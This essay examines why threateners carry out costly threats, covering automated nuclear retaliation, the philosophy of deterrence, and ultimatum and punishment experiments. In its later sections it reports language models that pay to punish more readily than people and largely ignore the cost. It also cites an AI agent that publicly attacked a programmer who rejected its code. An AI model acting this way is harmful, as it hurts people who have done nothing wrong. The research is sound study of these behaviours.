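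Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that the United States needs its own dead hand. One argument for such systems is that hypersonic and stealthy weapons leave leaders less time to respond before an attack cripples their communications. Support for such systems is still a minority view. In the *PONI Live Debate* held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a speaker who favoured using AI in almost all of nuclear command and control did not extend that support to releasing the weapons without human oversight.

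### Could a good leader intend to retaliate?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asks whether a rational and morally good person could simply resolve to retaliate, without relying on a machine or vengeful officers. He imagines a nation, N, whose only reliable protection from a rival superpower is the threat of retaliation. N is confident that a sincere threat will work, but fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. N also knows that retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and the fallout might wipe out the human race.

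Kavka draws three conclusions:

1. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The intention will probably prevent a catastrophe, and if it does, it harms nobody.
2. A leader who is both rational and good can't form that intention. Rationally intending to do something involves seeing sufficient reason to do it, and this leader sees conclusive reasons not to.
3. It can therefore be right for a good leader to try to corrupt himself, perhaps through some programme of re-education, until he cares more about retribution than about innocent lives.

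Strategists already recognised that a state could hand retaliation over to machines or to people eager to punish the attack. Kavka adds a third option, the leader's own future self. If the re-education works, the leader will retaliate. If he has never tried it, Kavka's second conclusion is a reason to expect that he won't, whatever he said beforehand. A leader who wants revenge for its own sake doesn't have this difficulty, unless a rational person can't aim at senseless revenge, a possibility Kroon (1996) considers in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*.

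The weakest part of Kavka's case is the assumption that a bluff would fail. He accepts that bluffing is generally promising and that few real situations fit his description, though he notes that Kahn and others thought nuclear deterrence worked only if the intention to retaliate was real. That seems doubtful, because an enemy can't know what a leader intends, and even a modest chance of losing its own cities is a strong reason not to attack.

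### The toxin puzzle

Kavka later restated the difficulty as a puzzle that doesn't involve war. A billionaire will put a million dollars in your account at midnight if, at that moment, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire is very good at detecting intentions, and you can keep the money without drinking anything. By morning, then, drinking the toxin would only make you ill. The puzzle is how you can intend at midnight to drink it when you already know this.

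Kavka thought that drinking the toxin could not be rational. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he points out that for a million dollars it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth. If that is rational, he argues, simply deciding to drink must be better still, because it spares you the night on the couch. Someone who insists on reconsidering in the morning avoids the illness but misses out on the million dollars.

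The argument is strong as advice about what sort of person to be, but weaker as an argument for drinking. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, explains that the couch makes execution automatic, so there is only one decision, made in advance, and its expected benefits can justify it. Without the couch there is a second decision in the morning, and showing that the first was rational doesn't show that the second is. Similarly, a doomsday machine retaliates automatically, while a leader who has promised himself to retaliate must still decide whether to do so after the attack.

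### Gauthier's defence of retaliation, and his retreat

In 1984 Gauthier applied this sort of reasoning to nuclear deterrence. If it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, he argued, it is rational to act on it. Finkelstein sets out his condition for a rational threat. Let p be the chance of an attack if the state sincerely threatens to retaliate, q the chance if it doesn't, and U the value the state puts on each outcome. The threat is rational if

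(1 − p) × U(no attack) + p × U(attack, retaliation) > (1 − q) × U(no attack) + q × U(attack, no retaliation).

Suppose peace is worth 100 to the state, suffering an attack without retaliating is worth 0, and suffering an attack and retaliating is worth −20, because of the extra deaths and fallout. Suppose the threat cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%. Making the threat then has an expected value of 98.8, compared with 90 for not making it. On Gauthier's 1984 view, a state that made the threat for this reason should carry it out if the attack comes, even though that means choosing −20 over 0.

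Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly argues that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Kavka and David Lewis treat making the threat and carrying it out as separate questions. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, describes the resulting paradox that forming the intention to retaliate may be right even though acting on it would only do "further, useless harm".

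By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind, because he now saw a difference between threats and promises. Suppose a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if the neighbour helps with his first. When his turn comes he would rather stay at home, but he is still better off than if he had never promised, because he got the help. But a threatener whose threat has failed is worse off than if she had never made it. She learns from the failure that her plan was a mistake, and Gauthier now thought it irrational to continue with a plan after learning that.

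He allowed one exception, for threats made under a policy. A firm that punishes every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on one punishment and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. But he thought that a policy could not justify what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the threatener if it failed, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained. On this view, a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat. The philosopher best known for defending nuclear retaliation therefore no longer defended it. Finkelstein reports that he later gave up the appeal to policies as well, because the first threat made under a new policy can fail before the policy has brought any benefit.

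Finkelstein tries to save part of the earlier argument. She changes the toxin puzzle so that intending to drink earns only a one-in-a-hundred chance of the million dollars, and the drink causes only a headache. At midnight you learn that you've lost. She argues that if you should drink in the original puzzle, you should drink here too, because you got the chance you bargained for. By the same reasoning, a threatener whose threat failed did receive a better chance that the threat would succeed.

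Finkelstein's test compares the value of the better chance that the threat secured with the full loss from carrying it out. In the nuclear example, the threat cut the chance of an attack by nine percentage points, and avoiding an attack is worth 100, so the benefit is 9. The state would lose 20 by retaliating, so it should not retaliate. Gauthier's 1984 condition multiplies the loss from retaliation by the 1% chance of having to retaliate, so it would approve the threat for any loss below 900, while Finkelstein's test would approve it only for a loss below 9. Her test could justify carrying out some threats that do the threatener little harm, but hardly the destruction of a continent. She also concedes that anyone who finds it absurd to drink the toxin after losing the lottery has a reason to doubt that one should drink it in the original puzzle.

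### Parfit's rational irrationality

The British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that people can benefit from becoming someone who carries out threats, but denied that this makes carrying them out rational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane, then begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats can't influence him in this state, so the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" because it was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

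Parfit imagines two people who share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can make the other his slave. The slave's best escape is to become someone who always ignores threats, and to let the bomber see it. This should work, because the bomber gains nothing by threatening someone who won't yield. But one day the bomber forgets that the former slave ignores threats, and says he will blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit says it was sensible to acquire the habit of ignoring threats, but not rational to refuse the coconut when refusing meant death.

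Gauthier replied that a person needn't stick to a disposition that has turned out badly. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story to answer this. In his version, ignoring threats once saved the man's life, so he has gained from the habit overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should still refuse the coconut and die, minutes before he would have been rescued.

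Parfit discusses Gauthier's claim that leaders could not intend to retaliate unless they believed that retaliation would be rational. He asks how they could persuade themselves of this if retaliation is both pointless and suicidal. The belief might be useful, but its usefulness is no evidence that it is true. A leader might need hypnosis or drugs to acquire it.

This seems decisive against the idea that a useful disposition makes every act that flows from it rational, but it is no reason to think that the acts won't happen. The man who took the drug does beg the robber to shoot, and a leader who has really become vengeful will fire. Parfit and the earlier Gauthier would disagree about whether to call that leader rational, but both would expect him to fire. Their dispute matters more for a leader who hasn't changed himself and is still thinking clearly, because he will hold fire if Parfit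 convinces him.

### Deciding by policy

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is close to Gauthier's 1984 position. An updateless agent picks the policy with the best expected result before it learns which situation it is in, then follows that policy even when it knows that doing so will leave it worse off. In the nuclear example, "retaliate if attacked" is worth 98.8 and "never retaliate" is worth 90, so an updateless leader who is attacked fires. The threat's failure doesn't show that the policy was a mistake, because he had already accounted for the 1% chance of failure when he chose it.

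Such an agent could have much of the deterrent power of a doomsday machine without building one, taking drugs or holding a false belief. It could also adopt a more careful policy than a crude machine allows, such as retaliating only when it is certain who attacked.

But the calculation holds only if the enemy can tell what the policy is. If the enemy can't distinguish a leader who would retaliate from one who wouldn't, both face the same chance of attack, and retaliating just adds 20 to the loss when an attack comes. It is hard to tell whether a human leader would retaliate, so the argument would apply better to a computer program whose code the enemy could inspect.

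Critics can answer as Parfit answered Gauthier. The leader in the bunker knows that the attack has happened, and he has no reason to make his actual situation worse just because the policy did well on average across the situations he might have faced. Defenders reply that leaders who reason this way are more likely to be attacked, because their enemies expect them not to retaliate. This reply is fair only if the enemy based its decision on an accurate reading of the leader, not on a guess.

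A threatener committed to carrying out its threats may also face an opponent committed to ignoring them. If each side commits before learning what the other has done, the threat fails and the threatener carries it out anyway. AI agents able to bind themselves would face the same danger.

### Whether people believe an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing. They argue that it should, because a computer will follow its program however disastrous the result. Their scenario involves a threat to use nuclear weapons first, which is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack. It is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.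 In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that the order is real.

| Sample | What each person read | Effect of automation on the believed chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
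|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | One version | Up about 12 percentage points | Down; strong opposition to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | One version, with softer wording | Up | Down, but not statistically significant |
| 117 UK Members of Parliament, October 2024 | Both versions, in random order | None; about 39% either way | Support for defying Putin down about 9 points |

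The softer wording left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The public still found the automated threat more believable, which is fairly good evidence for the basic claim. But the automated threat didn't make most people want to surrender. In the first study, 42% to 47% supported defying Putin in either version, and some of them probably thought he was bluffing.

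The MPs' answers are harder to interpret, because the MPs were no more inclined to believe the automated threat but were more inclined to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The sample is small, and because each MP saw both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

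*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that explicit nuclear threats are more credible and effective than ambiguous ones but have drawbacks for the country making them. The published version finds that automation adds little to those drawbacks. Compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control, an automated threat didn't significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament.

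A reliable source had told all of these people that the machine was on. A real government would have trouble proving that its machine was on. It could stage a test or make public statements, but its enemies would still wonder whether somebody could turn the machine off.

### The price of automation

In the first study, the public also put the chance of accidental nuclear use more than 13 points higher when a machine was in control. Whether a machine was in control made no significant difference to the MPs' estimates.

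The public's worry has some historical support. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the warning was a computer error and didn't report it up the chain of command. A machine programmed to launch on that warning would have launched. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have, because it required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and loss of contact with the leadership. The system in their Estonian scenario would fire on much weaker evidence, the detection of a missile launch or some aircraft.

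A commitment that nobody can recall also applies when the alarm is false, so automated retaliation must prevent more attacks than it launches by mistake. Suppose that automation cuts the chance of an attack from 2% a year to 1%. It then prevents, on average, one nuclear war every hundred years. If it also launches by mistake once every hundred years, it has no net benefit, since a mistaken launch would probably start a nuclear war too.

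Unlike people killed after a refused threat, those killed because of a false alarm may have had a government that did everything the threatener asked. An execution rate counts only refusals, so it would omit these deaths and make automatic threats look safer than they are.

Letting a person veto the launch is an obvious safeguard, but NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear security, warns that it may be necessary but not sufficient. People tend to trust computers too much, so an officer in the position of Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged a Soviet missile warning to be false, might accept the warning instead. He might also have no time to question it, because automated systems can act very quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, although the market recovered.

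A veto also restores some of the choice that the machine was supposed to remove, and an enemy who knows about the veto may hope that someone will use it. Better sensors don't have this drawback, but there is very little data from real nuclear wars to train or test them on.

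## Rejected offers and costly punishment, in people and language models

Economists have often studied a small-stakes version of the choice behind nuclear retaliation. Two strangers have some money to divide, and if one is greedy, the other can give up a few dollars to leave the greedy one with nothing. Many people do so, even though they have made no prior commitment and a reputation is worth little because the two won't knowingly meet again. If they do it out of anger or spite, a threatener with the same feelings might carry out a threat without needing an audience or a doomsday machine.

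### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. The standard prediction for two players who care only about money is that the responder accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers the smallest amount possible (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025, *Social preferences or moral concerns?*).

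Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $2. A responder who says no gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer. Alice faces the same kind of choice after Bob's refusal, because she moves last and can only hurt him by hurting herself too. The responder usually hasn't made a threat aloud, but both players know that a stingy offer might leave them with nothing. The responder is the threatener, the proposer is the target, a low offer is a refusal, and the $2 is the cost of carrying out the threat.

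Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced the game in 1982, with German economics students dividing small sums in marks. Some students turned money down, and many later experiments have found the same. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), proposers typically offer 40% to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 20%.

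Students playing for pocket money might be unusual. In 2006 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on games with 1,762 adults in 15 societies, including herders, foragers and farmers, for stakes of about a day's local wage. Responders decided which offers they would reject before they heard the real one. In every society some people were willing to pay to punish, and willingness rose as the division became more unequal, but the number who punished varied widely between societies. There is probably no single rate at which people carry out such threats, even in the same game with comparable stakes.

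### Three motives that look alike

A responder who rejects a $2 offer may dislike having less than the proposer, want to punish a greedy act, or enjoy the proposer's loss. These motives all lead to rejection here but to different choices in other situations.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave the best-known formula for the dislike of inequality in 1999. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the version for two players:

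U = x − α(y − x) if x is less than y

U = x − β(x − y) if x is at least y

Here x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The number α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much the player minds being ahead. If α is 0.5, accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 0.5 × (8 − 2) = −1. Rejecting is worth 0, so this responder rejects. An offer of $3 would be worth 3 − 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 1, so the responder would accept it. The threshold is $2.50. A higher α raises the threshold, but never as far as $5, because neither player is behind in an equal split.

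Dislike of inequality gives Alice no reason to press the button. She and Bob are equally rich until she presses it, so she would be paying $500 to create a large inequality. A threatener who dislikes being behind has a reason to carry out a threat only if the target is better off than she is, as might be true of a poor kidnapper threatening a rich family. To the extent that dislike of inequality explains why people reject offers, rejection rates therefore overstate how often people would carry out threats against someone no richer than themselves.

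The table gives the choices to expect from people who have only one of the motives, when the price is low enough.

| Motive | A greedy person makes a low offer | A dice roll sets the same low offer | A blameless, poorer person has money to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being behind | Reject | Reject | Leave it alone |
| Punishing unfair conduct | Reject | Accept | Leave it alone |
| Pleasure in another's loss | Reject | Reject | Destroy it |

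Real people mix these motives. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used data from an earlier experiment to estimate people's preferences, then predicted how those people would play the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the other person has no veto. They predicted that two quite different types would reject low offers. As dictators, one type would give nothing and the other would give a substantial share. A love of fairness seems an odd explanation for both types' rejections, since the first type wouldn't share when it was free to keep all the money.

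Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that "spite" drives all rejections of positive offers, and that moral concern only raises the amount a spiteful person insists on. But they count disliking having less than the other player as spite, so their result doesn't mean that every responder who turns down $2 would also hurt someone poorer.

### Paying to burn someone else's money

Money-burning experiments involve no offer. In the classic one, which Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald published in 2001, people won money by betting, with some getting arbitrary advantages. Participants could then pay to destroy other people's winnings, and most did. This is closer to pure spite than rejecting an offer is, although people may have resented the advantages or expected others to burn their money too.

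*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes a game in which a decider has 40 tokens and the target has a bonus of 100. Each token the decider spends destroys 5 of the target's, so the decider can destroy the whole bonus by spending 20, but gains nothing by doing so.

The amount that deciders burn can help separate their motives. If they compare only these tokens, a decider whose dislike of being behind (α) is above 0.25 would spend 15, because both would then have 25. Spending 5 more would put the decider ahead, 20 to 0, which a dislike of inequality can't explain. A decider who spends all 20 must want the target to lose for some other reason.

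In this experiment, the other reason may well be a sense of justice. Some targets had earned their bonus by getting answers from a language model, and the researchers designed the game so that deciders would mainly want to take away undeserved money. Isolating pleasure in another's loss would require deciders to burn the whole bonus of someone who had earned it honestly and had no more than they did. That would be the best laboratory evidence for the kind of spite that could make Alice press the button.

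### Anger that does not calculate

A person who can't help getting angry may do better than one who always calculates. The American economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank developed this argument in the late 1980s. In Frank's example, Jones is thinking of stealing Smith's $200 briefcase. Taking Jones to court would cost Smith $300 in lost earnings. If Jones knows that Smith only cares about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. If Jones knows that Smith would be furious and go to court whatever it cost, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Smith keeps it without having to go to court.

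Smith's anger commits him to retaliating, much as throwing the steering wheel out of the window commits a driver to going straight, but Smith doesn't have to do anything in advance. Unlike Kavka's good leader, who has to corrupt himself before he can sincerely intend to retaliate, Smith already has the temper, and he gets angry just when he would otherwise drop the matter.

But Jones has to know about the temper in advance. Frank therefore emphasized signs that are hard to fake, such as a flushed face or a shaking voice, and what people learn about each other over time. If a calm person could imitate these signs perfectly, anger would lose much of its value as a guarantee. Kreps and Wilson's model suggests it would keep some, because a few people who really would fight are enough to make others cautious about everyone.

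Like other commitments, anger fails to deter people who don't expect it. If Jones steals the briefcase because he misjudged Smith, Smith goes to court and loses another $100 overall, even if he gets the briefcase back. As with Alice's spite, most threats that are carried out should come from people whose anger surprises others.

### When selection favours spite

Natural selection can also favour spite when nobody notices it. Evolutionary success depends on an animal's share of the next generation, which it can raise by having more offspring or by leaving its rivals with fewer.

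Suppose three animals would each have 10 offspring. One of them gives up 1 offspring to destroy 6 belonging to a rival. It now has 9 out of 23, or 39%, up from a third. In a population of 1,000, the same attack would reduce the attacker's share from 0.1% to about 0.09%, because the benefit of the rival's loss is spread over everyone. Even among the three, the animal that stays out of the fight does best, with 10 out of 23. So spite benefits the attacker only when there are few competitors, or when it can direct the harm at the right ones.

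*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) lists finite populations and negative relatedness among the conditions that let spite persist. Negative relatedness means that the victims are less closely related to the attacker than the beneficiaries are. Red fire ants, a parasitoid wasp and some bacteria behave spitefully.

Patra and colleagues also built a model in which players of the ultimatum game copy successful strategies. Spiteful players offer only 10% but reject anything below 50%. Prejudiced players offer more to their own kind and demand less from them, and treat outsiders worse. Once this favouritism passes a threshold, spite abruptly becomes a dominant strategy. In the main example, the threshold is half the gap between the low and high offers, or 20% of the money.

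These models explain how a taste for harming rivals could arise, but they don't show how strong it is in people. They suggest looking for it in competitions for a fixed prize, where a threatener gains something from the target's loss, so carrying out the threat isn't pointless. The same could be true of AI systems trained by competition among a few agents.

### Threats in writing

In most of these experiments, nobody states the threat. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) let participants write one. The study paired 294 participants at Virginia Tech to divide $20. The first mover could share, keeping $5 to $9, or grab, taking $10 more and leaving the second mover $1 to $5. After a grab, the second mover could accept the division or destroy the whole $20, leaving both with nothing. In half of the sessions, the second mover could send a message first. Participants played 20 rounds,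 changing partners between rounds.

In a second version, the first mover had to grab twice, and the second mover could write only after the first grab. Just over half of the messages across the two versions contained a threat to punish.

| Message | First movers who then shared, simple version | Grabs punished, simple version | Grabs punished, two-grab version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 66% | 43% (59 of 137) | 43% (60 of 139) |
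| No threat | 46% | 18% (33 of 187) | 23% (38 of 164) |

Threateners carried out 43% of their failed threats in both versions, but only 17% of all 709 threats, because most threats worked. This is probably the cleanest measurement of how often threateners carry out a threat when doing so brings them no gain, though the sums were small and nobody else got hurt.

Dufwenberg and colleagues explain the executions with a model in which frustration causes anger. Frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best they can still get, and an angry player values the other's loss in proportion to it. Suppose the second mover expected $13 from sharing, but the first mover grabs $17 and leaves $3, so frustration is 10. If θ measures how prone the second mover is to anger, accepting is worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing is worth 0. The second mover punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about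 0.018.

In the model, the second mover punishes out of frustration, so they would have no reason to punish a grab they had expected. Making a threat can make it credible by changing what people expect, because the second mover then expects the first mover to give in and is angry when that doesn't happen. This differs from a dislike of inequality, which depends only on who ends up with what.

The participants' reported expectations fit the model fairly well. Second movers who were more confident of getting a fair share were more likely to punish a grab. But some of the 43% could have a simpler explanation, because people who were going to punish anyway may be the ones who make threats. About 30% of grabs were punished whether or not the sessions allowed messages, which fits that explanation better than the idea that making a threat makes someone more likely to punish.

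Dufwenberg and colleagues warn that this comparison is misleading because threats had already deterred some first movers. When they included second movers' plans in games where the first mover shared, messages raised the planned rate of punishment by about 6 percentage points. The same person was also more likely to punish after sending a threat than after sending another message. Both mechanisms probably matter.

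Even when angry, people weighed the cost of punishing. In the simple version without messages, second movers punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1, 38% when it cost $3 and only 8% when it cost $5. With messages, the rate fell less steeply, from 50% to 20%. The temper that Frank describes seems to be real, but a cost of a few dollars was often enough to keep people from acting on it.

Results from other experiments are mixed. *Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2019), an earlier draft of the study, describes an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which people mostly kept their promises but carried out only one of the five threats they could have. In an ultimatum experiment by Croson and colleagues, responders who threatened to reject low offers got better offers and were more likely to reject low ones. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest that people dislike acting inconsistently,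 which would give threateners a reason to carry out their threats even after they had calmed down.

### Four language models as outside observers

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about fairness and revenge, but they have no bodily anger and usually no money to lose. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would pay to punish by comparing 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a third-party punishment game.

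In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, who had no say. The divider kept between 15 and 20 points. An observer who had 10 points could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each round had a new pair of players, so the observer couldn't gain anything by changing a divider's future behaviour.

The models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models mostly followed a cruder rule. They didn't punish an equal split, but their rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split was 16 to 14 and then stayed high. They also responded less to the price than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

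Asking people and models to report their feelings before deciding made both punish more, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that something like emotion guides the models' choices. But a prompt about feelings could also lead a model towards the sort of text in which an indignant person acts on their indignation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises a similar doubt about its own results. Inducing sadness or disgust made most of the models it tested reject more ultimatum offers, as it does with people, but the models may have learned this pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

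The study covers only four models, although Liu and colleagues gave each one 1,017 personas based on the human participants. The models were GPT-3.5 from January 2024, o3-mini from January 2025, and versions of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from March and May 2025. By the end of 2026 all of them were at least a year and a half old. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to the price than the other two, which suggests that later models may calculate more. The human participants also had little at stake, since a point was worth a hundredth of a yuan and even the highest price came to about one US cent. The points were worth nothing to the models.

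Unlike a threatener carrying out a threat, an observer who punishes the divider has made no demand and has not been defied, and the divider may not have expected punishment. But both give up something of their own to make another agent worse off, with no prospect of gain. A model whose choice to do this barely depends on how much it gives up would be more dangerous as a threatener than a person who takes that loss into account.

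The rule the models followed offers some protection, though. They punished unfairness by harming the player who had behaved unfairly, and a target who refuses an extortionate demand hasn't been unfair. Someone who wants to punish wrongdoers also has no reason to hurt a hostage like Carol, who has done nothing wrong, although someone who wants Bob to suffer might hurt her because he cares about her. The greater danger may come from a model that mistakes an ordinary refusal for an injustice. This seems to have happened when an AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had turned down its code.

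### A test in which retaliation was hardly possible

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found almost no sign that models retaliate after being punished, which seems to conflict with the preceding evidence.

Groups of four agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each agent got 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each agent, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each agent earned more by keeping its own tokens. After seeing the contributions, an agent could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another, up to ten times per target.

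This kind of punishment makes people's contributions rise sharply, but it made the models' contributions fall slightly. Several models punished the agents that had contributed most, which some people also do, often as revenge for having been punished themselves. To check for revenge, Teo measured the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 for every size of model.

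Teo correctly concludes that the models weren't retaliating, but they had little opportunity to. The prompt that asked for a punishment decision listed what each agent had put in the pot that round. It omitted any punishment the deciding agent had received earlier, and punishers were anonymous. Even an agent inclined to retaliate would not have known that it had been punished, or by whom.

The experiments therefore don't conflict. Liu and colleagues showed the model an unfair act and asked how it would respond, whereas Teo looked for a response to an injury that the prompt didn't mention. Some models in Teo's study punished generous agents even in the first round, before anyone had a grievance. Confusion seems a more likely explanation than spite, because this punishment varied erratically with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt, and the largest model tended to punish low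 contributors instead.

All of Teo's models also came from one family, Qwen 2.5, released in 2024. The largest had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of the time.

### What newer models do

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models a fixed series of ultimatum offers and changed what they would get for rejecting. This is a good test because a model with a real preference should change its answers when the payoffs change. Only one of the twelve switched from rejecting to accepting at the point the payoffs implied. Two rejected nearly every offer in the standard game, even though accepting always earned more points. Another accepted every offer, including in all 540 games where accepting gave it 10 points and rejecting guaranteed it 40.

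A model that rejects every offer, including generous ones, is probably not responding to the offers at all, so it would be wrong to read its record as extreme spite. An average rejection rate doesn't distinguish spite from a failure to understand the game. The target of a threat might not care about the difference, since a model that carries out threats for no reason does as much damage as one that does so out of spite.

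In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of them stopped cooperating as soon as their opponent did. In ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 0.3% of the time after its opponent had defected. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 93% and 4.5%.

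In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more in the current round by defecting, whatever the other does, so this apparent revenge requires no immediate sacrifice. It may also lead the opponent to cooperate again. Carrying out a threat after the target has refused the demand has neither advantage.

The last round is more informative because cooperating can't affect later rounds. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in it, as backward induction predicts, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they don't apply backward induction. Either way, some fairly recent models act against their own interest even when they can't gain from it later. The behavior was kind in this case, but it isn't safe to assume that a model will drop a costly threat just because that is the rational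 move in game theory.

There is little evidence of spite itself. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tested eight models for envy by having them choose how to allocate points. Llama 4 Maverick tended to choose options that reduced a peer's points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the same cooperative option every time. Yet a version of DeepSeek-V3 was among the heavy punishers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Together, these results are much more consistent with a model that has learned to enforce fairness than with one that enjoys other players' losses.

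*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measured how often models broke a public promise in a way that hurt both themselves and the group. The average across six games ranged from 3% for GPT-5 to 14% for DeepSeek-v3.2, with 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these cases came from two of the games, and no model did this in two others. A general preference for causing harm should have appeared more evenly across the games, so many of these broken promises were probably mistakes.

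People may do little to discourage models from punishing on their behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged rejecting an ultimatum offer for someone to be no less appropriate for a model than for a person. A user whose agent carried out a costly threat could plausibly expect the same tolerance, at least if the other side had been unfair.

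Models may also expect too much punishment from others. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Ungar and Guntuku (2026) asked models to predict how people would react to 450 violations of social norms, and the models overestimated punishment and underestimated tolerance. An agent with this bias could give in to threats that a human threatener would have dropped. If it made a threat itself, it might treat carrying it out as normal.

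## Economic sanctions imposed after the threat has failed

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or aid that one or more countries use to make another change its policy. A threat usually comes first. The government making the threat is the threatener, though most of the literature calls it the sender. Much of the harm falls on the target country's people, who are hostages in the wide sense. Unlike an angry person, who can punish someone while knowing exactly what they themselves will lose, a government that imposes sanctions may simply have expected the other side to give in to the threat.

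Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) cites the American grain embargo of 1980, which cost the Soviet Union about $225 million in higher prices and the United States an estimated $2.3 billion in exports. American farmers presumably sold some of that grain elsewhere, so the real gap was smaller, but the embargo was still expensive for the United States.

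Governments quite often threaten sanctions and then impose them when the target refuses to give in. If both governments could foresee everything, neither would have to bear the costs of sanctions. A target that would give in after a month of sanctions would do better to give in to the threat. If the target would never give in, the threatener would do better not to threaten.

### Fearon's bargaining argument

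War poses the same puzzle, because it destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two countries dividing $100. Either can start a war, which would cost each country $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if country A would win with probability p, and war would cost A a share a of what is at stake and its opponent a share b, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A between p − a and p + b.

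If both countries feel sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them. But they can't both be right, and rational leaders would know this. They could avoid the war by comparing what they know, so Fearon asks what stops them. One of his two main answers is that each side has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight, and a reason to lie about both. (The other is that a side may be unable to commit itself to keeping the settlement.)

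On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

Fearon proves that, in a simple model, a statement that costs nothing to make changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are more informative, but they can also make war more likely because a government often shows its resolve by taking steps that are hard to reverse.

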